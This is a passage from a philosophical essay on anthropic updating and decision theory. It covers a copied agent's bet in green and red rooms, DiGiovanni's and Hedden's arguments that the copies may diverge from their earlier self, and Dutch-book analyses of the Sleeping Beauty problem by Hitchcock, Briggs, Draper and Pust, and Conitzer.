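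A defender can avoid this by refusing, in the dark, to give "my walls are green" any probability. Neal's rule doesn't need one. Joel Pust, a philosopher whom Ackermans criticises, has argued that nobody can update on a self-locating belief from an earlier credence, because they couldn't have had a credence in it at the earlier time. But the copy may have practical reasons to want a probability. If the light switch in every green room gives a painful shock, the copy will want to know how likely its own switch is to hurt, and knowing that some switches certainly will doesn't help it decide whether to use its own. Once it has a probability that its walls are green given heads, and another given tails, it can update on the colour of its walls.

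Copies that wake with the lights already on never spend the minute in the dark, but they can still work out what they would have thought during it. It is hard to see why missing that minute should lower their confidence in heads by forty percentage points.

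## Keeping the update and accepting the disagreement with one's earlier self

A copy will accept Yudkowsky's bet if it conditions on its green walls, treats its answer as settling everyone else's, and chooses by expected value. Someone can grant this and still think that the earlier self is right to want the copies to refuse, and that the copies are right to accept because they have evidence the earlier self lacked. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) gives the fullest defence of this position.

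### Belief and the needs of a decision rule

DiGiovanni traces the case against updating to a view he calls pragmatism. Pragmatists think you should endorse an updating rule only if the acts you base on its credences meet the standards of good choice, such as never adding up to a guaranteed loss. They think a rule that fails this test has nothing else in its favour. DiGiovanni asks them to imagine a life that consists of a single decision, so that nobody can exploit a pattern in their bets. Few people would conclude that any credence is then as good as any other.

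DiGiovanni also thinks pragmatists apply principles such as simplicity selectively. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks followers of EDT should not update, allows such principles to constrain an agent's prior. DiGiovanni sees no reason to use them to choose between priors but not between updating rules.

The pragmatist's method has the odd consequence that a person's credences depend on which decision theory they accept. When each copy has its own bet, a follower of CDT needs a credence of 90% to keep to the plan, while a follower of EDT needs 50%. Someone unsure which theory is right would need a credence somewhere in between, and if a lecture on Newcomb's problem changed their mind about decision theory, they would also have to change their credence about a digit of pi. DiGiovanni can't think of another subject on which beliefs ought to follow one's views about how to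 act. He quotes Joe Carlsmith, who finds it unattractive to "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing". DiGiovanni's later essay *How to not do decision theory backwards* makes the more general complaint that people start from the action they want to recommend and then adjust their principles until they get it.

None of this shows that 90% is correct, so DiGiovanni also derives the update. Let w be a possible world and x an observation. The probability that I observe x in w is the probability that I exist there, multiplied by the probability that I am then one of the observers who see x. If "I" refers to a first-person perspective that could equally well have belonged to any observer in w, this gives

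P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × (observers in w who see x) / (all observers in w).

Someone who thinks their existence was guaranteed in any suitable world sets the first factor to 1 and gets SSA with a wide reference class. Someone who thinks they were more likely to exist in a world with more observers gets SIA. In the rooms example, the first factor is the same for heads and tails, so both get 90%.

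The derivation assumes that I could have been any of the observers, which defenders of the minimal reference class deny. DiGiovanni presents his own reading only as a plausible alternative to theirs. The case of the copy that wakes in the dark and wonders about its walls supports the 90% better, because it doesn't need a theory of what "I" refers to.

Another objection is that EDT with updating counts the copies twice. In Christiano's example, a calculator gives the right answer 99% of the time. If you start out 50% confident in a mathematical statement and the calculator displays "true", it seems clear that you should bet on the statement at odds of up to 99 to 1. But suppose that a great many copies of you have calculators like this, and you care about them all equally. Ninety-nine times as many copies see "true" if the statement is true as if it is false, and they all bet as you do, so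 EDT with updating will accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1. DiGiovanni replies that one factor of 99 reflects how likely the statement is, and the other reflects how much your choice affects if it is true. He sees no principled objection to an agent that takes both into account. His reply explains why the agent uses each number, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the resulting bet is obviously bad.

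### Three versions of the room bet

EDT recommends the best action available to the agent, and DiGiovanni's defence depends heavily on which actions count as available. Committing to a policy is also an action, and it removes some of the choices the agent would otherwise have had later.

Suppose the agent exists before the experiment and can bind its copies. It thinks the bet is bad, so it binds them to refuse. The copies that wake up in green rooms wish they could accept. A green copy estimates that the commitment has cost $5.60, while the earlier self estimates that it has saved $20. Unless binding the copies was expensive, the agent's disposition to update has caused no loss that it could foresee.

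A pragmatist will ask in what sense this agent endorses the update when it arranges for its copies to act as though they had never made it. DiGiovanni answers that a copy under a commitment has no decision to make about this bet, so no principle about decisions applies to it. The copy still uses its 90% credence wherever it has a choice. If the experimenter then offers it a private bet on the coin that the commitment didn't cover, it will bet on heads.

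If the earlier self can't bind the copies, it goes to sleep expecting to lose $20, and the copies accept the bet. Anyone who knows the rules but not the colours will agree with the earlier self that the bet was bad, but every copy that accepted expected to gain $5.60. DiGiovanni denies that accepting is a mistake just because the whole sequence is bad when judged beforehand. He takes the same view of counterfactual mugging, in which Omega flips a coin, asks for $100 if it lands heads, and if it lands tails rewards agents that would have paid. He thinks an agent that hears of the game in advance should commit to paying, but an agent that is "born into" the problem, and first hears of it after the coin has landed heads, should keep its money.

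In the last version, nobody exists before the experiment. A machine creates twenty people who know the rules and already see green or red walls. None of them ever valued the bet at −$20, so those who see green break nobody's plan by accepting it. Armstrong would have them follow the plan a predecessor would have made. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, objects to this kind of appeal, because the usual reason for binding a later self is that an earlier self wants it bound, and these people had no earlier selves.

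| Before the experiment | What the green copies do | By the earlier self's estimate | By a green copy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can bind its copies | Refuse | Saves $20 | Gives up $5.60 |
| The agent can't bind its copies | Accept | Loses $20 | Gains $5.60 |
| There is no agent | Accept | No earlier self to judge | Gains $5.60 |

Dividing the cases this way makes small details important. Suppose the machine makes the twenty people in the dark and turns the lights on a minute later. During that minute each of them gives heads a probability of 50%, and if they can commit themselves, they all commit to refusing. If the lights are on from the start, the green ones accept. The stakes, the people and the final evidence are the same in both cases. Armstrong's principle rules out this kind of difference, and many readers will share his intuition that a minute of darkness shouldn't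 matter. A defender can answer that the darkness matters because it gave people a chance to make an agreement before they knew who would benefit.

### Rationality at a time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden gives a general theory on which rationality doesn't require the copies to agree with their earlier self. The theory applies the requirements of rationality separately to each "time-slice", which is a person at a moment. Hedden holds that what you ought to believe at one time doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future opinions should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's opinions.

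Hedden argues that people who share all their evidence ought to agree, and that the same standard applies to one person at different times. Fickle Frank is an apparent counterexample. He is a physicist who favours four interpretations of quantum mechanics in turn over a single day, although he learns nothing new. He seems irrational, but nobody thinks this of physicists at a conference whose opinions are just as varied, so a person seems to need to agree with himself more than with others. Hedden attributes the difference to evidence, which Frank's time-slices all share and the physicists don't. By this standard the earlier self and the green copy are like two of the physicists, since only the copy has seen the walls.

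Hedden's main argument uses cases in which a person is copied. A woman he calls Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. It destroys her body and builds two perfect duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre is now Lefty, Righty, both or neither. But nobody has to settle this to work out what Lefty should believe about, say, the weather, because only Lefty's evidence matters. A rule that ties your credences to those of your earlier self makes what Lefty should believe depend on whether Pre *is* Lefty, and Hedden thinks that is a good reason to give the rule up.

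In the rooms, it likewise doesn't matter whether any of the twenty copies is the person who went to sleep. Armstrong and Hedden agree on this, since both think that identical people with identical evidence should respond alike whether or not they had a predecessor. But this premise doesn't favour either of them. Armstrong infers from it that copies without a predecessor should act as if they had a plan, and a follower of Hedden can infer that copies with a predecessor needn't follow one.

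*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012), a doctoral thesis, works out the practical side of the view and adds an account of options. Hedden argues that your options are just the decisions you are able to make now. It would be wonderful if someone had discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but it isn't true that you ought to bring this about, because you can't. A sequence of acts spread over several days needs the cooperation of your later selves, so it is never one of your options, and nobody can fault you for failing to choose it. Similarly, a green copy can choose to say yes or no, but it can't choose to have been bound by its earlier self.

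Under the test in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, a requirement of rationality is irreducibly diachronic (about how attitudes fit together over time) if someone can violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. The earlier self and the green copy both have sensible credences, and the earlier self prefers the policy with the higher value while the green copy chooses the answer with the higher value. So if the reversal is irrational, and the premises about the update and the link are sound, some irreducibly diachronic requirement must exist, but Hedden denies that any does.

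But his theory doesn't supply the 90% credence. He proposes replacing the usual rule for changing credences with a single rational prior, so that your credence at any time should be that prior conditional on all your present evidence. To apply this in a green room, you need to know what the rational prior implies about "my walls are green", which is what defenders of the minimal reference class dispute. The theory defends the copy's choice against its earlier self's criticism only if that credence is right on other grounds.

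#### Intending and binding

Intending to do something later isn't the same as binding yourself to do it, though people do seem to control their later choices simply by making up their minds. DiGiovanni examines this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million in the large box only if it expects you to take that box alone, even when you can see the money. He calls the person who thinks about the problem beforehand "0-you" and the person who sees the boxes "1-you". If 0-you can bind 1-you to leave the small box, 0-you should do so. But if 0-you only forms an intention to leave it, 1-you, who can already see the money, gains nothing by honouring that intention.

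Someone may object that there is always some delay between an intention and the act, so nobody could ever do anything if intentions had no authority. DiGiovanni replies that in nearly all cases either nothing relevant changes in the meantime or the intention produces the act and leaves no further decision to make. He also denies that everyday self-control shows intentions have authority, because there the earlier self changes what the later self prefers. If you work up the will to go to the gym, going home has become the less attractive option by the time you get there. If you promise to keep a friend's secret, your conscience later makes you not want to tell it. But he finds it hard to imagine working up the will to leave a box of money on the table to the point where taking it would feel worse.

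This is a claim about psychology as much as about rationality, and it's weaker for the green rooms. The earlier self only needs the copies there to decline a gamble that looks unattractive, and a person who had resolved to do that an hour ago might feel uncomfortable about going back on it. If that discomfort is strong enough to change what the copies want, DiGiovanni will count the resolution as a successful commitment. He worries about people who mistakenly think they have committed themselves. They give up an available gain to honor the commitment, but since they could have decided otherwise, they may never have had the benefit of being committed.

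### What an agent would rewrite in itself

Yudkowsky's strongest evidence against updating was that, before the experiment, an agent that updates would rewrite itself to stop updating. DiGiovanni agrees that it should, but points out that an agent that makes itself updateless fixes the probabilities it has at that moment, which already reflect everything it has learned. It has a reason to control its responses to future observations, but not to undo its responses to past ones.

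Two rounds of the paperclip bet show how much this matters. After the first round of copying, everyone who saw green goes to sleep again, and the experimenter copies each of them into twenty more rooms, using the same rule and the same digit of pi. He then offers one joint bet to everyone who has seen green both times, which creates one paperclip on heads and destroys l paperclips on tails. Seeing green once makes the odds of heads 9 to 1, and seeing it twice makes them 81 to 1.

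| When the agent fixes its policy | Odds of heads at that time | Accepts the bet if |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 1 to 1 | l is less than 1 |
| Between the rounds | 9 to 1 | l is less than 9 |
| Never | 81 to 1 | l is less than 81 |

If the bet would destroy five paperclips on tails, an agent that committed to a policy before the first round refuses it, because its expected value at that time was −2 paperclips. A copy that can first rewrite itself between the rounds values the same bet at +0.4, so it tells its successors to accept. It is then as updateless as the first agent, but its policy treats the first set of green walls as evidence. Self-modification therefore shows that each agent wants to stop updating from that point on, but not that it objects to updating as such.

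*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls the product of such a rewriting "Son of X", where X is the agent's previous decision theory. Son of X has no reason to pay Omega if Omega approached it before the rewriting. If Omega made its prediction before the rewriting but approaches the agent afterward, the choice can depend on X. Son of CDT keeps its money because the rewriting couldn't have caused the prediction, while Son of EDT may pay because having become an agent that pays is evidence about what Omega predicted.

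Stopping at the present moment can look arbitrary. In an exchange under the 2024 essay, a commenter imagines that you resolve to study updatelessness and, if it turns out to be correct, to become updateless by the prior you have today, not the one you will have when you finish. When you finish, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the subject, and that only a historical accident prevented it. You might then ask why you shouldn't act as though you had made it. DiGiovanni answers that a hypothetical predecessor might think you were making a mistake, but you have no reason to think so yourself. Another commenter asks whether you would want your ten-year-old self to have had the power to lock in its outlook forever.

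The first commenter also predicts that, since every agent has a motive to bind its successors, most minds that make decisions in the universe will eventually descend from agents that stopped updating. DiGiovanni doesn't find it strange that updating could be correct even if almost nobody did it. Those minds won't update because their predecessors bound them, but his predecessors didn't bind him, so what is best for them is a poor guide to what is best for him. This seems right as far as it goes, because how common a way of choosing becomes depends on who had the power to impose it, and that power doesn't make it correct for anyone else.

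### Updating as a change in what one cares about

There is another way to describe the copy that accepts the bet, on which its opinion about the coin drops out. The two possible runs contain forty positions that a copy might occupy, twenty on heads and twenty on tails. Give each position a weight of 1/40 and multiply it by the bet's total result in that run:

(20/40 × $12) − (20/40 × $52) = −$20.

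This is the earlier self's figure. Now leave every weight alone, but suppose that a copy in a green room attaches no importance to how things turn out from the red positions. The sum becomes

(18/40 × $12) − (2/40 × $52) = +$2.80,

which is half of the $5.60 that the copy calculates by updating. Conditioning on green also drops the red positions, and then doubles what is left so that the weights again add up to one. Doubling never changes which option comes out best, so an onlooker couldn't distinguish a copy that has learned something from a copy that has stopped caring about half the positions.

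If updating is only a change of concern, the reversal is much less puzzling, because the earlier self and the copy want different things and so may well disagree. The copy wouldn't be dynamically inconsistent, since that requires unchanged values. The commenter who argued with DiGiovanni suggests something similar, that updating might be correct for people whose goals refer to themselves in particular and incorrect for everyone else. This view also makes sense of agents who decline to update. *Disentangling four motivations* lists a direct concern for unrealised worlds as one reason to pay Omega, and unlike a commitment, this reason also applies to agents who were born into the problem.

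The description fits counterfactual mugging better than it fits the rooms. Someone whom Omega asks for $100 knows they aren't in the world with the $10,000, and they can intelligibly care about that world or not. A reader of DiGiovanni says that you care about both branches before the toss, and stop caring about the other one after seeing the result. In the rooms, however, seeing green walls rules out neither heads nor tails. People in red rooms exist in both cases, and the copy that accepts the bet already counts every dollar they stand to lose, so it still cares about them and has only stopped valuing the bet as someone in a red room would.

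The marbles are a more serious difficulty. A person who draws green and becomes 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green has learned something about the bucket. Describing this as a loss of interest in people who drew red would be absurd, even though the same arithmetic would permit it. DiGiovanni readily admits that "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds", but he denies that forming a belief means deciding how much to care about each possible world. His defence works only if the copy's 90% is an opinion about the coin, because otherwise the earlier self and the copy could not share all their goals and still reasonably choose differently.

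In an interview with Robert Wiblin, printed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano calls the disagreement over updatelessness largely semantic. He thinks the two camps find different questions interesting and use words like "right" differently. That is plausible when one person is asking which policy to build into a machine and the other is asking what to do now. It is less plausible when both are in a green room and must answer the experimenter, because one says yes and the other says no.

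### Sure losses and shared goals

The usual objection is that a predictable reversal makes the agent exploitable. Suppose that before the copying, the experimenter offers a side bet that loses $31 on heads and wins $33 on tails. The agent values this bet at $1 and takes it. Afterwards the copies accept the room bet, which wins $12 on heads and loses $52 on tails. Together the bets lose $19 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

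| Bets taken | Worth to the earlier self | Worth to a green copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Side bet only | +$1 | −$24.60 |
| Room bet only | −$20 | +$5.60 |
| Both | −$19 | −$19 |

An agent that can bind its copies avoids the loss by taking the side bet and binding them to refuse the room bet. An agent that can't bind them could still protect itself if the experimenter offered the room bet only to those who had taken the side bet, because it would foresee the outcome and decline the side bet. It loses when the room bet will be offered whether or not it takes the side bet. Even then, the loss comes from the room bet, on which the agent already expected to lose $20. The side bet improves its expected result by $1 and makes the loss certain.

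Hedden points out that a Dutch book spread over time is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two selves, and the table shows why. The earlier self does better by taking the side bet whatever the copies do, and the green copies do better by taking the room bet whatever the earlier self did, but both would prefer that neither had accepted. When two prisoners end up worse off in this way, many philosophers think that neither has been irrational. Hedden says the same of two selves, and he accuses anyone who treats the loss as proof of irrationality of assuming that a person's time-slices are under an obligation that separate people are not. (EDT recommends cooperating with a psychological twin, but that doesn't help here. The copies remember whether their earlier self took the side bet, so refusing the room bet can't be evidence about it.)

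His opponents have reasons for assuming the opposite. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction to the subject, treats dynamic inconsistency as a fundamental problem for existing decision theories and compares it to pressing the snooze button every morning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sleeper has learned only that it's morning, whereas the copy has seen its walls. Still, both know beforehand what they will want later and would pay to prevent it.

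That willingness to pay supports a second objection: an agent that always wants to bind its successors has already rejected its own rule. If it would pay $15 for a device that stopped its copies from accepting, why shouldn't the copies save the $15 and refuse? Carlsmith raises this question about a traveller stranded in the desert, where a driver will rescue him only if the driver expects to be paid in the city. The traveller would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm if he didn't pay, so it seems simpler just to pay. DiGiovanni answers with a case in which the driver's demand falls on someone else. Suppose your mother, who values your life as much as you do, meets you in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. In the desert, you might have been glad to bind her to do it, but it's hard to see why she should now that you are safe.

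The story shows that you can want to bind someone without having to think they would be irrational if left alone. But it differs from the rooms case, because your mother knows that burning the money can't do anyone any good once you are safe, whereas a green copy doesn't know that the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, the copy's refusal saves the group $52.

An agent that updates may also point out that refusing to update is no guarantee against disagreement with one's plans. DiGiovanni notes that the proof that EDT with the minimal reference class always agrees with the best plan relies on two conditions. The agents who share your evidence must be exactly those who act as you do, and you must care about their winnings as much as your own. He describes ten people in separate cubicles. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket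 may take a bet that wins, for example, $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Beforehand, the policy of accepting is worth

(1/2 × 1/10 × $6) − (1/2 × $1) = −$0.20

to each person. Someone who sees a red jacket, refuses to update and counts only their own winnings values the bet at (1/2 × $6) − (1/2 × $1), or +$2.50, and accepts against the plan. Someone who updates lowers heads to 1/11, values the bet at about −$0.36 and refuses. So an agent that gives up the update in order to stay faithful to its plans will sometimes break them for that very reason, if its link with the others is weak or it is selfish. This doesn't vindicate updating in Yudkowsky's bet, where the link is perfect and the goals are shared.

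The hardest objection rests on those shared goals. The players in a prisoner's dilemma don't care about each other, but the earlier self and all twenty copies want exactly the same thing, and they foreseeably get less of it than they could have. Hedden replies that even people with a common aim can fail in this way if they disagree about how to achieve it. He thinks that whatever concern you owe your future selves should be reflected in what you want now, and that no further principle is needed to forbid joint failures.

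That describes two physicists with different data, but it doesn't exactly describe the rooms. Like the planner and the decider in the donation problem, the earlier self and the copy agree about what the bet is worth as seen from a green room and as seen from a red one. They disagree only about whether the copy should choose by the average of the two figures or by the one that applies to it, and no further evidence about the coin could settle that. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that agents who side with the average are responding to something outside decision theory, akin to cooperating with one's past self. A copy could accept that description, keep its 90% credence, and refuse the bet out of loyalty to its earlier self. DiGiovanni would think the copy has no obligation to refuse, and would expect it to take the bet.

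## What losing bets show about belief

Copies that accept the room bet lose an average of $20 a run. Yudkowsky blames their credence, followers of CDT blame the way the copies count their own influence, and defenders of updateless choice blame them for deciding again. DiGiovanni thinks they made no mistake. Most of the evidence about who is right comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, where philosophers have worked out which combinations of credence and decision theory lead to losing bets.

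### Hitchcock's book against halfers

*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) uses a Dutch book to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 if the coin landed heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
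| Monday ticket | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday ticket | none | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer considers all these prices fair and would want to buy at a discount of one cent. A thirder values the waking ticket at a third of $20, or $6.67, and won't pay $10 for it.

A bookie can guarantee a profit from a thirder in the same way only if he stays away on Tuesday and Beauty doesn't know that he will. He sells her a ticket on Sunday for $15 that pays $30 on heads, then one on Monday for $20 that pays $30 on tails, and she loses $5 either way. If she knows he will stay away on Tuesday, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday, so her credence in tails falls to 1/2 and she refuses the second ticket. If he sells her the tails ticket on both days, she makes $5 on tails.

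Hitchcock rules out such tricks by having the bookie sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, states the requirement in terms of the bettor, who must be willing to accept the bets even when she knows exactly how and when the bookie will offer them. Yudkowsky's bet meets this standard. The experimenter has read the digit of pi, but he makes the same offer whatever the digit is, and a green copy learns nothing from the offer that it can't see from its walls.

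A Dutch book like Hitchcock's can also be made in the rooms case. Suppose the earlier self bets $10 at even odds on heads, and each copy in a green room then bets $1 at even odds on tails. On heads the group wins $10 and loses $18, and on tails it loses $10 and wins $2, a net loss of $8 either way. Copies that follow CDT and have stayed at 50% will take these bets if the experimenter adds a cent to the winnings, while copies that have updated to 90% will refuse. If a sure loss were enough to refute a credence, it would refute Yudkowsky's 50% too.

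### When credences and betting odds differ

In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb agree with Hitchcock that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, but deny that her credence in heads should therefore be 1/3. In their Forgery case, someone offers you an even bet that a fair coin has landed heads. The notes on the table are real if the coin landed tails and perfect forgeries if it landed heads. You should refuse the bet, because you can only lose real money or win worthless paper. But you still have no reason to change your credence in heads from 1/2.

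Their Hallucination case is closer to Beauty's situation. On tails, you get two real offers of an even bet on heads. On heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you can't know. An offer that seems to reach you is therefore equally likely to be the first real one on tails, the second real one on tails, the real one on heads, or the hallucination. With a stake of s, accepting is worth

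(1/4 × −s) + (1/4 × −s) + (1/4 × s) + (1/4 × 0) = −s/4.

Again you should refuse, although your credence in heads is still 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb say this is because the size of the bet, or whether there is a bet at all, depends on the event you are betting on, and you can't tell which bet you are getting. They think Beauty has the same problem, because the Tuesday bet on heads is offered only if it will lose.

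The comparison with Hallucination is weaker than it looks. A halfer who wakes gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings, so her present bet is worth s/2 − s/4 − s/4 = 0. Bradley and Leitgeb get a negative value by adding the Tuesday bet to the Monday bet. Someone planning on Sunday would add the bets, and so would a follower of EDT on waking, but a halfer who follows CDT considers only the present bet and has no reason to refuse it. A thirder can also object that replacing the hallucination with sleep removes one of four equally likely possibilities, which leaves heads with one of the remaining three. Bradley and Leitgeb ask what Beauty knows that the person in Hallucination doesn't, and the thirder can answer that Beauty knows she is awake.

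Still, Forgery is enough to show that credences and betting odds can differ, and this also applies to Yudkowsky's bet. If the green copies split the result equally, as in Bostrom's division of responsibility, the size of each copy's share depends on how the coin landed. A copy could then sensibly bet as if heads were 50% likely while believing that it is 90% likely.

### A book with one bet on Monday

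Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they have their own worries about Hitchcock's Dutch book. Beauty makes the waking bet once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, so a halfer who follows EDT counts the tails loss twice and refuses the bet. Draper and Pust therefore propose a Dutch book in which Beauty learns that it is Monday before the bookie offers her the second bet.

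David Lewis thought Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, then raise it to 2/3 by conditioning on its being Monday. Suppose that on Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on tails, and that on Monday, after learning the day, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 on heads. She has spent $35 and will get $30 back. She makes the Monday bet only once, however the coin landed, so it doesn't matter whether she follows CDT or EDT. The same bets also guarantee a loss for Schwarz's version of Beauty, who also moves from 1/2 to 2/3.

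It fails against double halfers, who still assign heads a probability of 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, and so won't pay more than $15 for the second ticket. Many of them follow a rule that Conitzer (2015) discusses in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. They discard the possible worlds that their evidence rules out and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In the rooms, this rule gives the same answers as the minimal reference class.

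Draper and Pust's idea also applies to the rooms. Suppose the rooms are numbered, and the experimenter offers a bet only to the green copy with the lowest number, after telling it that it has that number. A green copy has a 1/18 chance of having the lowest number on heads and a 1/2 chance on tails. A copy that is 90% sure of heads conditions on this and returns to 50%, in agreement with its earlier self. A copy that stayed at 50% when it saw green, and then conditions, falls to 10%. If the earlier self paid $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads, and this copy pays $27 for one worth $30 on tails, together they spend $42 and receive $30 whichever way the coin lands. Only one copy bets in either case, so the loss doesn't depend on how it counts the others' choices. To avoid the loss, the copy must also refuse to condition on having the lowest number, as a double halfer would.

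Conitzer thinks the double halfers' rule is untenable for a reason unrelated to bets. In his example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday she sees how one fair coin landed, and on Tuesday she sees how another landed, but she can't tell the days or the coins apart. When she sees heads, the probability that the two coins match is plainly 1/2, because seeing one coin gives her no evidence about the other. But the rule discards only the world with two tails, and the coins match in just one of the three that remain, so it gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. If someone then tells her what day it is, the rule goes back to 1/2, whichever day it is.

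A follower of CDT with these credences would sell a ticket paying $30 on a match for about $10, then buy it back a few minutes later for about $15. A follower of EDT might never make this losing trade. If both coins landed heads, she sells two tickets after seeing heads and loses on both. Counting both losses, she won't sell for less than $15, assuming she treats her choice as evidence only about wakings with the same evidence. She therefore bets sensibly on a credence that Conitzer thinks nobody could reasonably hold, so avoiding losses doesn't show that a credence is right.

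### Matching the credence to the decision theory

Sleeping Beauty bets often allow this kind of compensation. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, a forum essay that calls betting arguments a red herring, considers a bet offered at each waking that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Before the experiment, a plan to accept every time is worth (1/2 × $4) − (1/2 × $3), or 50 cents. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT both accept the bet. The thirder values the present bet alone at (2/3 × $2) − (1/3 × $3), or 33 cents. The halfer values accepting at 50 cents because she expects to win twice on tails.

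Briggs proves that these two agents always agree about such bets. For each possible world, let P be its prior probability, N the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X her gain there from accepting the bet once. A thirder who follows CDT has a credence in each world proportional to P × N, and counts a gain of X. A halfer who follows EDT has a credence of P and counts a gain of N × X. Both of them accept exactly when the sum over all worlds of

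P × N × X

is positive. This sum is also the ex ante value of accepting at every waking. If several bets each have a positive value by the same prior, they can't add up to a loss in every world, so no Dutch book works against either agent. The proof assumes that Beauty gives the same answer whenever her evidence is the same, and that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin.

Agents with the opposite pairings are vulnerable. Hitchcock's book works against halfers who follow CDT, because they don't count N at all. Briggs gives another book that works against thirders who follow EDT, because they count it twice. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking she takes a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She ends up $5 down on heads, and also on tails, where she wins $5 twice. On waking, a thirder who follows EDT values the second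 bet at

(2/3 × $10) − (1/3 × $20) = $0,

so a small improvement in the odds will persuade her. Under CDT she would count only one win of $5, value the bet at −$3.33, and refuse.

Briggs finds the same pairing when the aim is accuracy instead of money. A belief held on Monday doesn't cause the matching belief on Tuesday, so a follower of CDT should count the accuracy of her belief at each waking separately, which favours thirding. For a follower of EDT, one belief is decisive evidence of the other. Adding up the accuracy scores would reward her twice for the same belief, so she should average them, which favours halfing.

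This still doesn't show which pair is right. To choose between them, Briggs uses Technicolor Beauty, a case where an irrelevant colour changes a halfer's credence in heads. Briggs counts this against halfing and, because halfing is paired with EDT, against EDT too. Briggs is arguing from belief to decision theory, while Yudkowsky argues in the opposite direction. Milano also starts from belief. In *Bayesian Beauty*, she argues that thirding satisfies the ordinary principles of rational belief, and that this explains why Dutch books don't work against it. Briggs's Dutch book shows that the explanation holds only for thirders who don't also follow EDT.

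### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same evidence each time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a case in which her evidence differs. She wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. A fair coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite of her Monday room (black after white, white after black).

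On Sunday, she can buy a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands grey. In a white or black room only, she can buy a $24 ticket that pays $33 if the same coin lands opposite.

| Monday, then Tuesday | Sunday ticket | Waking tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White, black | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, white | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

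When Beauty sees white walls, the last row drops out. Each remaining row contains one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. "Opposite" therefore has a probability of 2/3. A follower of CDT values the waking ticket at 2/3 × $33, or $22, and won't pay $24 for it. A follower of EDT reasons that white and black rooms are alike in every way that matters, so if she buys the ticket here, she will also buy it in a black room. She values buying at

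(2/3 × $18) − (1/3 × $24) = +$4.

She buys, and she would also buy in a black room. Beforehand, however, this policy had an expected value of (1/2 × $18) − (1/2 × $24) = −$3.

According to Conitzer, her mistake is to judge the ticket by a biased sample of black rooms. Seeing white rules out the row with a black room and a grey one, the only row where buying in a black room loses money, so she counts black-room purchases only where they win. In Briggs's cases, a halfer's credences don't reflect how many identical wakings a world contains, and EDT compensates for this because the agent counts the bet at each of them. Here no world contains two white wakings, so there is nothing to compensate for, but under EDT she still counts the purchase in the black room.

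A follower of EDT could refuse to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer compares this to seeing Kim be kind to someone on her left and drawing no conclusion about how she treats people on her right. The Dutch book still works even if Beauty thinks there is a 1% chance that the colour matters. Beauty could also leave the grey rooms out of her reference class and keep only the white and black ones. Her credence in "opposite" would then be 1/2, and she would refuse the ticket, but her only reason to leave out the grey rooms would be the bets. Defining a reference class by green walls in Yudkowsky's problem has the same weakness.

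The book also works without memory loss. In another version, two women share a bank account, and the coins determine whether the experimenter wakes one of them, the other, or both at once. If each takes her own choice as evidence of the other's, they lose $2 for certain. Like the people with marbles, they are ordinary people with the right credences. Conitzer concludes that the book counts seriously against EDT. He suggests that its followers might limit it to cases where a choice is evidence about the environment instead of about similar choices, but he isn't sure that this would be coherent. An updateless agent avoids the loss by refusing the waking ticket, because the policy of buying it is worth −$3.

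Perfect copies in green rooms all have the same evidence, so a copy that follows EDT and keeps its credence at 50% is safe from a certain loss. Giving the copies cards with different patterns would bring its credence back to about 90%. The experimenter could then guarantee that it loses, as long as it still expected every copy to answer alike.

### A wrong credence that pays

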